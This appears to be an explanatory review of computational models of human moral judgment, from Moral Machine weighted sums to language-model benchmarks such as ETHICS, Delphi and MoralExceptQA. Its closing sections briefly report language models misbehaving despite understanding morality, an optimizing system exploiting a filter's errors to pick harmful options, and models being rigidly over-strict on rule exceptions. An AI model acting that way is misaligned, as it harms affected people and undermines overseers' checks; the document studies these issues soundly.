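The basic model gives each of the 20 types of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a fixed value and adds up the values on each side of the dilemma. A logistic function then turns the difference between the two totals into the probability that someone saves the left side.

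A fuller version adds two rules, bringing the total to 22 weights. A side loses points if the car has to swerve to save it, and also if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The neural network has over 3,000 adjustable numbers but receives the same information: how many characters of each type are on each side, where the car is heading and who is crossing legally.

The researchers fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

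| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Summed values of the characters | 71.9% |
| Summed values and two rules | 75.6% |
| With six more named features | 76.0% |
| With further comparisons, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| With two-way interactions | 76.4% |
| With three-way interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

The ceiling comes from a lookup table that gives the majority answer to each dilemma. It is too high because the table is scored on the same answers used to find the majority. For example, if people are evenly divided about a dilemma but only three of them answer it, the majority answer matches 75% of those answers on average, although nobody could predict new answers better than a coin toss. The network may therefore be closer to the real limit than 80.4% suggests.

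The weighted sum already did well with as much data as a large laboratory experiment provides, and more data hardly improved it. The network did badly on small samples. In an earlier analysis of 12.5 million decisions, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the network outperformed the weighted sum only with more than about 100,000 decisions.

The average gap of 1.2 percentage points between the 22-weight sum and the network can hide large errors on rare kinds of dilemma. Suppose people decide one kind of dilemma 78% to 22%, and a model predicts the minority answer. Correcting the model raises its accuracy on those dilemmas by 56 points, but if they make up 1% of the data, overall accuracy rises by only about half a point.

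### Which errors to learn from

The biggest error of the 22-weight sum, an obvious place to look for ways to improve the model, probably comes from a problem with the data. In this dilemma, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats instead. The model predicted that 11.5% of people would let the car hit the humans, but 99.4% of the 649 participants are recorded as doing so. In 44 very similar dilemmas, the share was between 11% and 26%. With 649 answers, chance can't explain such a difference.

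Noise distorts the comparison in less extreme cases too. If the noise in the data has variance *σ²*, then:

*average (data − model)² = average (truth − model)² + σ²*

Among millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps between the data and the weighted sum's predictions will mostly be the noisiest ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the weighted sum with the network's predictions instead of with the data. The network learns from many similar dilemmas at once, so a fluke in one barely affects it (it predicted 16.8% in the case above). This method works only if the network's errors are small compared with the noise, and it can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

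In each of these examples from the 2019 analysis, the car is heading for the person listed first, who is crossing illegally, while the other side is crossing legally. The table gives the share of people who save the first person.

| Dilemma | Actual | Weighted sum | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman or cat | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Man or cat | 69% | 31% | 73% |
| Boy or old man | 65% | 35% | 66% |

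In the weighted sum, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweigh the difference in value between a human and a cat. Most people apparently give these penalties much less weight when avoiding them means killing a human to save an animal. This context dependence reverses the predicted majority in all three examples.

### One feature or a twenty-way interaction

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the model needed a rule favoring humans in any choice between humans and animals. They added that rule and five similar features, for choices between young and old, more and fewer, fit and fat, female and male, and high and low status.

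The rule about humans is simple to state but complicated in terms of the raw inputs. It applies when one side has only humans and the other only animals. To establish this from the list of characters, one has to check that both types of animal are missing from one side and that all 18 types of human are missing from the other. Let each *x* be 1 if the type in question is present and 0 if it isn't. The feature is then:

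*h = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ⋯ (1 − x₂₀)*

Multiplying this out gives a term that contains all 20 variables, so the rule is a twenty-way interaction. There are about 138 billion ways to pick 20 of the 40 character counts, far too many to test one by one. But once someone has identified the feature, a model needs only a single weight to represent it.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a blind search for useful features. They started with 1,562, made up of the original features and all their two-way and three-way interactions, and repeatedly removed those whose weight might be zero. The remaining 181 features predicted 75.8% of choices, slightly fewer than the model with the 22 original weights and the six named features.

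The researchers also gave the six features to the network. This improved its predictions when it was trained on small samples but not on large ones, which suggests that with enough data the network had learned equivalent features. Supplying the right features can therefore replace a large number of labelled cases.

This twenty-way interaction is easier to learn than it sounds, because a learner can count the animals on one side and the humans on the other, then check that both counts are zero. A neural network can easily represent these simple steps.

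The website's design also helped the network. Every session included two dilemmas that set humans against animals, whereas drawing three characters at random for each side would have produced only about one such dilemma in 700. The designers had deliberately varied all six features because they already suspected that these mattered. The network's success is therefore weaker evidence that a learner could discover such features in ordinary moral verdicts.

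After three more rounds of corrections, the additive model had about 210 weights and matched the network's accuracy. Its weights are easy to misread. A man and a dog have almost the same individual value (0.34 and 0.33), because separate features for humans against animals now capture the preference for humans. The model also has a feature for which side has more characters, in addition to the characters' own values. In dilemmas about numbers, the larger group therefore gets a bonus however small the difference, a jump that a smooth function of the numbers wouldn't have.

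### Three patterns tested in new experiments

The later rounds revealed some more specific patterns. Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people to test three of them, and registered their predictions before collecting the data.

People chose between saving a dog and saving a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the crossing signal and the car's lane, 63% to 78% saved the criminal, compared with 79% to 91% for the other humans. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that people exclude criminals from the protection humans usually get, but the same result would occur if people gave criminals a low value in every dilemma. The evidence that the value of criminals depends on whom they are compared with is that the fitted model needed a separate feature for choices between criminals and animals. Confirming this would require an experiment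 that also set criminals against other humans.

An additive model has to treat the choice between a girl and an old woman the same way whether or not another woman is added to each side, because the extra woman adds the same amount to both. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, people saved it five to eight percentage points less often if an adult was with the child. Three of the four comparisons were statistically significant. When the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal, seven of eight comparisons showed no significant difference.

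Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law, but not adults, because children may not know better. A penalty for each person who crosses illegally, instead of one for the whole side, could also explain the drop. But then adding an adult to both sides should make people save the child's side more often when the other side is crossing illegally, and it did not. The result is therefore good evidence of an interaction. Changing the scale can't remove the interaction, because equal scores can't produce different percentages.

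**Missing signals.** Without a crossing signal, it is unclear whether pedestrians are at fault. In choices between a woman and a man, or an athlete and a large person, people saved a woman or athlete in the car's path at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. They saved a man or large person in the car's path less often than that. For an adult man, the rate was 14%, while the halfway rate was 25%. Agrawal and colleagues propose that people already want to save the woman or athlete, so they assume that the man or large person was at fault.

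The model adds its weights in log-odds, which may explain part of this. The midpoint between 40% and 10% is 25% in percentage points but 21% in log-odds. Near 50%, where the answers about women and athletes were, the two midpoints are almost the same.

The directions of these effects were more stable than their sizes. On the website, 37% to 56% of people saved the criminal over the dog, about 20 points fewer than in the experiment. An accompanying adult lowered the rate by 11 to 13 points on the website and by five to eight points in the experiment. Weights estimated from the website's visitors may therefore predict other people's choices poorly, even when the model uses the right features.

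### One person's weights from eight answers

All these models predict the same answer to a dilemma for every person. Predicting an individual's answers is harder because a typical visitor judged only about 14 dilemmas, too few to estimate 20 weights for that person. Richard Kim and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*.

They replaced the types of character with more abstract features, such as female, old and doctor. An answer about a female doctor then provides information about all women and all doctors. They also assumed that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, so that other people's answers can fill the gaps. For a single weight, a simplified version of the estimate is:

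*estimate = (x/s² + μ/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)*

Here *x* is the weight estimated from the person's own answers, and *s* is its margin of error. The group's average weight is *μ*, and *t* measures how much people differ. Suppose the group's average is 1, with *t* = 0.5, and someone's eight answers give a weight of 3, with *s* = 1. The combined estimate is 1.4. Four times as many answers would halve *s* and raise the estimate to 2.

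The full model also learns which weights are correlated across people. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about an infant helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people, using eight answers from each person to fit it and five to check its predictions. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of people. A model that treated everyone separately couldn't improve this way, because it wouldn't use one person's answers to predict another's. But using the group's answers to estimate each person's views also makes people with unusual views look more ordinary than they are. Someone who ruled out an action absolutely would seem merely reluctant until they had answered many more questions.

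The same weights also predicted how long people took to answer. Among 1,727 American visitors, answers were slowest in dilemmas where the model predicted a probability of swerving close to one half.

### Combining 1.3 million voters

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a car to make the choice society would make. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of 23 features to the choices of each of 1.3 million visitors, then averaged the weights. In an emergency, the car would pick the option that scores highest under the average weights. The researchers proved that if this average model represents the population, most of the common voting rules would accept the same option.

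The system's accuracy, meaning how often the average model agrees with a vote among the individual models, was 98.2% with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures don't measure how well the system predicts human verdicts, so they are not comparable with the 76.8% of Agrawal and colleagues.

The average model and the voting model can disagree when a few people have very strong weights. Suppose option A scores 1 point higher than option B for two voters and 3 points lower for the third. The average difference is −1/3, so the average model picks B. In the voting model, the first two voters each have an 84% chance of choosing A and the third almost never chooses it, so A wins with 56% of the expected vote.

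The models of individual voters were imprecise. In simulations with 20 features, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to find the right winner only 75% of the time, and the real voters had answered about half as many. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Averaging cancels random errors, but it can't add an interaction that every model lacks, because the average of many weighted sums is another weighted sum. For example, if every voter put humans before animals regardless of the crossing signal, averaging their models would not recover that rule.

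Models of a person's judgments predict better when that person answers more questions. In a later project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants compared up to 100 pairs of options, and their personal models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

### Thresholds and shortcuts in kidney allocation

Researchers have also fitted such models to choices between kidney patients. In an early study, which Noothigattu and colleagues describe, Rachel Freedman and others asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patients. The researchers gave each type a weight that reflected how often people would prefer it to the others. A computer program then used the weights to choose between plans that matched the same number of patients with donors.

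Noothigattu and colleagues object that such weights don't measure how much society would gain from treating each patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the weights have a ratio of nine to one, but this doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable. A slight preference that nine in ten people share would produce the same ratio.

More recent work examines whether people decide by anything like a weighted sum. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues had 20 Americans explain their choices between patients. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Three cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on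 average. Some participants just counted how many features favored each patient.

One participant put years of life gained first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. This is a lexical rule with some tolerance, and it can lead in a circle. Suppose that a gap of less than five years counts as close:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
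| C | 16 | 0 |

Patient A beats B and B beats C on dependents, but C beats A on years. No model that gives each patient a single score can reproduce all three choices.

Cousins and colleagues built a model that can learn many of these shortcuts from a person's choices. It fits a curve for each feature, which can be a straight line, a step or something in between, and adds up the results. For real participants, the curves could also depend on one other feature. The table gives the average accuracy of models fitted to individual people. The last column is for five simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews.

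| Model | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Learned curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The learned curves clearly helped with the simulated people but hardly at all with the real ones. Real people may use thresholds less than they report, since an explanation given afterwards may not describe how they decided. The test cases may also seldom reveal a threshold. If patients have zero, one or two dependents, someone who cares only whether a patient has any will often choose as a weighted sum predicts. The difference is clearest when one patient has one dependent and the other has two.

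For one participant in the first study, the curves showed that whether a patient had dependents mattered much more than how many, and that extra years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The model with these curves predicted 78% of the person's choices, compared with 76% for the weighted sum. That difference is well within the variation between test samples, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the curves, though they describe more plausibly how the person decided.

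Even this model can't represent the circular choices among A, B and C. Cousins and colleagues assume that someone's choice between A and C follows from the other two comparisons, which implies that each patient has a score. They acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate this and describe their assumptions as an ideal people would want to follow. A model based on this ideal may correct some of a person's mistakes, but it could also overrule a shortcut the person endorses.

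### Features that nobody included

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the features before anyone answered. Forty-two numbers fully describe a Moral Machine dilemma between pedestrians, so a model given those numbers has all the information the participant had. The deaths are certain, and nobody has a name, a family or a history. Noothigattu and colleagues mention that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, and they question whether gender and profession should count at all.

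The label "criminal", like the word "murder" in a description, also does some of the moral work in advance.

Several people in the kidney interviews wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their decision. If they made different assumptions about the missing details on different days, their answers could look inconsistent.

Forced choices also hide finer trade-offs, as *Robots in the moral loop* notes about sacrificial dilemmas. They don't record hesitation, which *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes as pervasive in kidney studies.

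A model trained on another 15 million answers to the same kind of dilemma would still not learn whether it matters that someone pushed one of the pedestrians into the road.

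## How well language models extend moral judgments to new cases

Outside designed experiments like the Moral Machine, people usually describe moral situations in words, and nobody has a list of the features that matter in them. A *language model* is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. It can take an ordinary description, so researchers don't have to choose the features in advance. It has also learned a lot about how people talk about right and wrong before it receives any labelled cases. Researchers can get verdicts from it by *prompting* (giving it instructions and perhaps a few examples) or by *fine-tuning* (training it further on labelled cases).

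### Clear cases and hard cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 human-labeled examples. In the part on everyday morality, a narrator describes doing something, and the model predicts whether people would call it clearly wrong. Other parts cover justice, duties, virtues and well-being.

The researchers left out genuine moral dilemmas. Several people relabelled each example, and the researchers dropped examples with low agreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and each needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Disagreement between people therefore explains little of a model's low score.

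ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a hard one. According to *Ethic-BERT* (2025), the researchers who built the hard set trained two small language models and kept the examples on which these models made the largest errors. The table gives the accuracy of several other models on everyday morality, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings | 63% | 44% |
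| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 87% | 49% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90% | 63% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 85% | 59% |
| GPT-3, prompted with a few examples | 73% | 66% |

The drop suggests that the fine-tuned models relied on superficial cues, but some of it comes from how the researchers chose the hard cases. They used two models to choose them, one of which was a smaller version of BERT, and BERT will do badly on cases that such a similar model got wrong. GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning on ETHICS, lost only seven points.

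The scoring exaggerates the drop in some other parts. In the part on duties, a model gets credit only if it answers all four questions in a related group correctly. ALBERT-xxlarge got 64% of the ordinary groups and 37% of the hard ones right. If its mistakes were independent, its accuracy on single questions would be 89% in the ordinary groups and 78% in the hard ones (the fourth roots of 0.64 and 0.37), which is a much smaller drop.

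Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to score the well-being in a situation, using the logistic link to turn the difference between two scores into the probability that the first situation is more pleasant. RoBERTa-large ranked 80% of ordinary pairs correctly. In a trolley case, it scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and not pulling it at −7.9, a 96% preference for saving the larger group. But it scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,101 at only 11.5, a 98% preference for the smaller prize. An additive model with a positive weight on money would always score the larger prize higher. So a model can rank most pairs correctly without having learned that more of a good thing is better.

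The models were also poor at recognising disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories that had divided Reddit users and checked whether three models were less certain about them than about clear cases. Given one story of each kind, the models were less certain about the divisive one only 56% to 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

### What 1.7 million judgments taught Delphi

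*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. The judgments came from earlier projects, including ETHICS. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), the institute put Delphi online, and people began posting its answers on social media almost immediately.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's answers matched 93% of human labels on cases it had not trained on. When trained on only 0.1% of the data, or about 1,700 judgments, it matched 86.9%. A thousand times as much data only about halved the error, from 13.1% to 6.8%, whereas under the finite-class bound, halving the error takes only twice as many cases.

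One likely reason is that Delphi started from a model that already contained a lot of information about everyday life, so a small number of labels could train it to apply that information. The remaining errors may involve many unusual situations that each appear only a few times in the data, and some may come from noise in the labels.

Accuracy depended on the kind of training example as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues compared training on simple acts, such as "speaking", with training on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture gave higher accuracy (89.7% against 87.1%) with only a seventh as many examples. This makes sense if weights depend on context, because a model can't learn how much the library matters from a verdict on speaking alone.

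In a further test, the researchers wrote 259 situations that added context to simple acts. For example, Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. When the context shifted people's judgments, Delphi's answers always shifted in the same direction, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the shift also had to match.

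Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with general-purpose models. Without examples, GPT-4 matched 79.5% of the labels and GPT-3 matched 60.2%. With 30 examples, GPT-3 matched 82.8%. This large improvement suggests that GPT-3 needed to learn how these labels worked as much as it needed moral knowledge. Delphi had a big advantage in this comparison because it had trained on labels from the same sources.

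Some of those labels are not moral verdicts. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first Delphi paper, objects that the data include medical advice and other judgments that have little to do with morality. The answer to "should I do my homework?" can depend on your desires, your goals or the rules, and the question is ethical only when the answer depends on the rules. Delphi, for instance, judged that throwing a metal ball is dangerous. Its 93% accuracy therefore measures how well it matches everyday social judgments in general, mostly those of educated white Americans.

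Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries it misjudged. The answer is so obvious that few people would write it down. A child wouldn't need to be told, but a model that learns from examples may give the jobs too much weight.

Small changes in wording could also change Delphi's judgments. The researchers combined 213 social groups with 38 human rights, in statements like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the roughly 8,100 statements, but with only 0.2% when the wording was that people *should* have the right. The two wordings are not quite equivalent, since someone can think people should have a right that they lack in practice. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labeled becoming a robot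 "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a cyborg is still partly human and people might draw the same distinction.

To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that combines Delphi with ten explicit moral rules, such as "do not kill". The program splits a situation into parts, judges each part using Delphi and the rules, and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", the parts include the genocide and the greater good, and the final verdict is negative. The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on provocative questions from the website and 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary cases. Explicit rules can thus help with cases that are rare in the data, but they can also reduce accuracy on common ones.

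### When people allow an exception

Delphi's high score came from cases similar to its training data. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested it and other models on less familiar cases. Their test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 cases about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't do cannonballs into the pool at a particular summer camp. The researchers systematically varied whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit, and who would suffer.

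Americans' answers depended heavily on these details. Only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front of a line, while 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. Only 3% thought it was acceptable for a man to break all his neighbor's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter if someone would otherwise kill his son.

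The models had to predict whether most people would allow the exception. The table includes an *F1 score*, which reflects performance on both answers, so a model can't score well by always predicting no.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Errors that were too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 61% | 46% | 100% |
| Delphi | 61% | 49% | 98% |
| InstructGPT | 64% | 54% | 99% |
| InstructGPT with intermediate questions | 66% | 64% | 67% |

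Delphi and InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, judged cases almost as if not breaking the rule outranked every other consideration. When Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT explain its answers, 79% of the explanations cited the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. Delphi could take account of context when judging a bear hunt, but it showed little of this ability when judging exceptions to a stated rule.

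The last row shows the effect of asking InstructGPT about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before asking for a verdict. Jin and colleagues based this method on the theory that people judge by what everyone affected could agree to. It made the errors less one-sided. Most of the improvement came from the cases about lines, where the F1 score rose from 42% to 62%. In the property cases, the F1 score reached 71%, the same as always answering no.

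The intermediate questions did not help predict what share of people would say yes. The predictions were off by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 35 for random guessing. A model that is somewhat better at picking the majority's side may therefore still be unable to predict whether a case is close.

These scores are for models from 2022 or earlier, and the language models of late 2026 are far more capable. But even a perfect score on MoralExceptQA would now be hard to interpret, because the cases and answers have been public for years and a newer model may have trained on them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise this problem in *Beyond Verdicts*, which surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, 66 of which used fixed sets of cases. A better test would use new cases and new human verdicts on them.

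### Learning from a few hundred labels

Language models already encode so much knowledge that a small number of labels might be enough to adapt one to a new moral task. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for recognising which moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) a text involves. This task differs from predicting verdicts but is related to it, because a model has to detect a feature before it can weigh it.

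Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 examples from tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. They then tested it on four other kinds of text, such as arguments and short stories by psychologists, and compared it with the original model.

| Examples | Result on new kinds of text |
|---|---|
| 50 or 300 | often worse than prompting alone, especially for loyalty and sanctity |
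| 3,000 | better for care, fairness and authority; worse for loyalty and sanctity |
| 30,000 | better for most values, but prompting alone still best in 12 of 20 comparisons |

On text from the original sources, however, a smaller model that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned in earlier work did better than prompting. Labels from one source may teach a model that source's habits along with the values, which helps only when new cases come from the same source. The sample-size guarantees assume that they do, and when that assumption fails, a model that already knows a lot can do worse with a few hundred labels than with none.

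Careful prompting was an easier way to improve the results. Asking about all five values together worked much better than asking about each one separately. On Reddit comments, the F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The values often occur together, so an answer about one helps predict the others.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, used a small set of labels to predict verdicts. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, such as stealing and euthanasia, with 50 contexts for each. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so only about 17 people judged each scenario. Their system, COMETH, combines these answers with a language model:

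1. The language model reduces each scenario to its main act, such as "shoots a stranger", and the program groups scenarios with the same act.
2. Within each group, the program puts scenarios together if people's answers to them had a similar distribution.
3. The language model lists short descriptive features that distinguish these clusters, such as "armed attacker", and checks which scenarios have them.
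4. The program learns a weight for each feature. It uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a cluster, and predicts that cluster's most common answer.

COMETH therefore allows limited context dependence. A feature can have one weight for stealing and another for killing, but the program doesn't look for interactions between features.

Morlat and colleagues tested COMETH with three *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They report that COMETH matched the majority's answer in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when they asked the same models directly. The second figure is surprisingly low, since random guessing among the three permitted answers would get 33%. It seems to count any other response as a failure. With one of the models, Llama 8B, 20% to 55% of responses were not one of the permitted answers, depending on the prompt.

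Qwen 80B, the largest of the three models, always gave a permitted answer, so it allows a fairer comparison. It matched the majority in 45% of scenarios on its own and 59% as part of COMETH. The table breaks these rates down by act, averaged over the prompts.

| Act | Qwen 80B asked directly | Qwen 80B with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
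| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |

COMETH did much better than Qwen alone on three acts and worse on the other three. The biggest improvement was for euthanasia, where Qwen alone did far worse than guessing, so it must usually have given a verdict that most participants rejected. Its judgments of euthanasia seem to differ from participants' in overall level, which a few labels can correct.

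The comparison also favors COMETH in two ways. First, COMETH learned from people's answers to 48 other scenarios about the same act, while Qwen alone was given none. A fairer test would include those answers in Qwen's prompt. Second, the features in step 3 appear to come from clusters that already included the test scenarios. If so, some information about the right answers leaked into the system. The study is decent evidence that people's answers about the same act help a language model, but weaker evidence that clusters and feature weights are the best way to use those answers.

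With 17 judges per scenario, the majority answer is uncertain. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night. About 10 people chose "support", 4 "neutral" and 3 "blame". The margin of error on the 59% support is about 23 percentage points. In closer cases, another 17 people could easily have produced a different "correct" answer.

### Changing one feature at a time

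A model can match many human verdicts while weighing the features of a case differently. Trolley problems can reveal this because researchers can vary one feature and keep the rest fixed. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared the answers of 19 language models, in over 100 languages, with 40 million human answers from the Moral Machine. Most of the models did not agree closely with human preferences. Agreement was about as close in languages with little available text as in widely used ones, so a shortage of text is probably not the main reason for the mismatch.

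Models also share some human biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that *omission bias*, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, is even stronger in models than in people. *Road Rage Against the Machine*, by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that people and language models share a blame bias against driverless cars.

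An amplified bias can be hard to notice if one checks only how a model ranks cases. For example, a model might give each factor the same weight as the average person in the 42-country study but have an extra bias of one point in log-odds against acting.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| Model with extra omission bias | 61% | 49% | 28% |

The model ranks the three cases in the same order as people do, and each feature changes its judgments by the right amount, but its majority verdict differs from people's in loop and footbridge. This pattern means that the model's judgments are shifted by about the same amount in all three cases. Comparing only the differences between cases would miss this shift, and comparing only the verdicts would make it look like a problem specific to loop and footbridge.

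Omission bias, a preference for inaction, is harder to measure if it changes with the wording of the question. When a model is asked whether to act or whether to refrain, its answers may also reflect a preference for saying "no". *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure omission bias independently of this kind of framing. It also aims to allow for philosophers' disagreement about whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, because if they are, part of what researchers call a bias is a moral position.

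### Predicting a verdict and acting on it

In all of these tests, a model judges a case that somebody else has described. Snoswell and colleagues argue that this leaves out most of what a person does when facing a moral problem. In nearly all of the papers they surveyed, the description already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. A model could do well on ETHICS and still fail to notice during a long task that it was about to read someone's private letters.

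A model that identifies the problem may still not act on its judgment. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that language models' understanding of morality is far better than their behavior, and that how well a model understands moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will conform to them. The same gap exists in people. In Jiang and Harvey's study, for example, participants' estimates of what others would accept differed from what they said they would do themselves. Even a model that predicts human verdicts perfectly needs something else to make it act on them.

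A model that predicts moral judgments can be used to filter what another model writes. Jiang and colleagues had a language model propose several next sentences for a story and kept the one that Delphi rated most positively. Human raters found that the characters in these stories behaved better, and the quality of the writing did not decline.

A filter needs to be more accurate than its average score suggests if the system it checks is looking for the most effective option. Suppose a predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful acts, and its errors are independent. The chance that it approves at least one of *k* harmful options is:

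*1 − 0.99ᵏ*

If a filter wrongly approves 1% of harmful options and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1% for a single harmful option, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If a harmful option would achieve the system's goal better than the harmless ones, the system will tend to choose it whenever the filter approves it. The errors that matter are then the ones the system finds as it searches for options, and these may be nothing like a random sample of everyday cases.

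The other approach is to train the model's own conduct. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to test how far such training carries over to new situations. Training a model on cases similar to those in a test of its behavior improved its results on that test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over further. This reduced the model's own misbehavior in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though someone else had to make the decision in the training cases.

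This may be because good advice includes reasons. Many rules fit a set of correct choices, including narrow ones that apply only to cases like the test. A reason eliminates many of these rules by showing which features of the case the choice depends on. If this is right, a labelled case with an explanation can be as useful as several without one, both for predicting what people would say and for getting a model to act accordingly.
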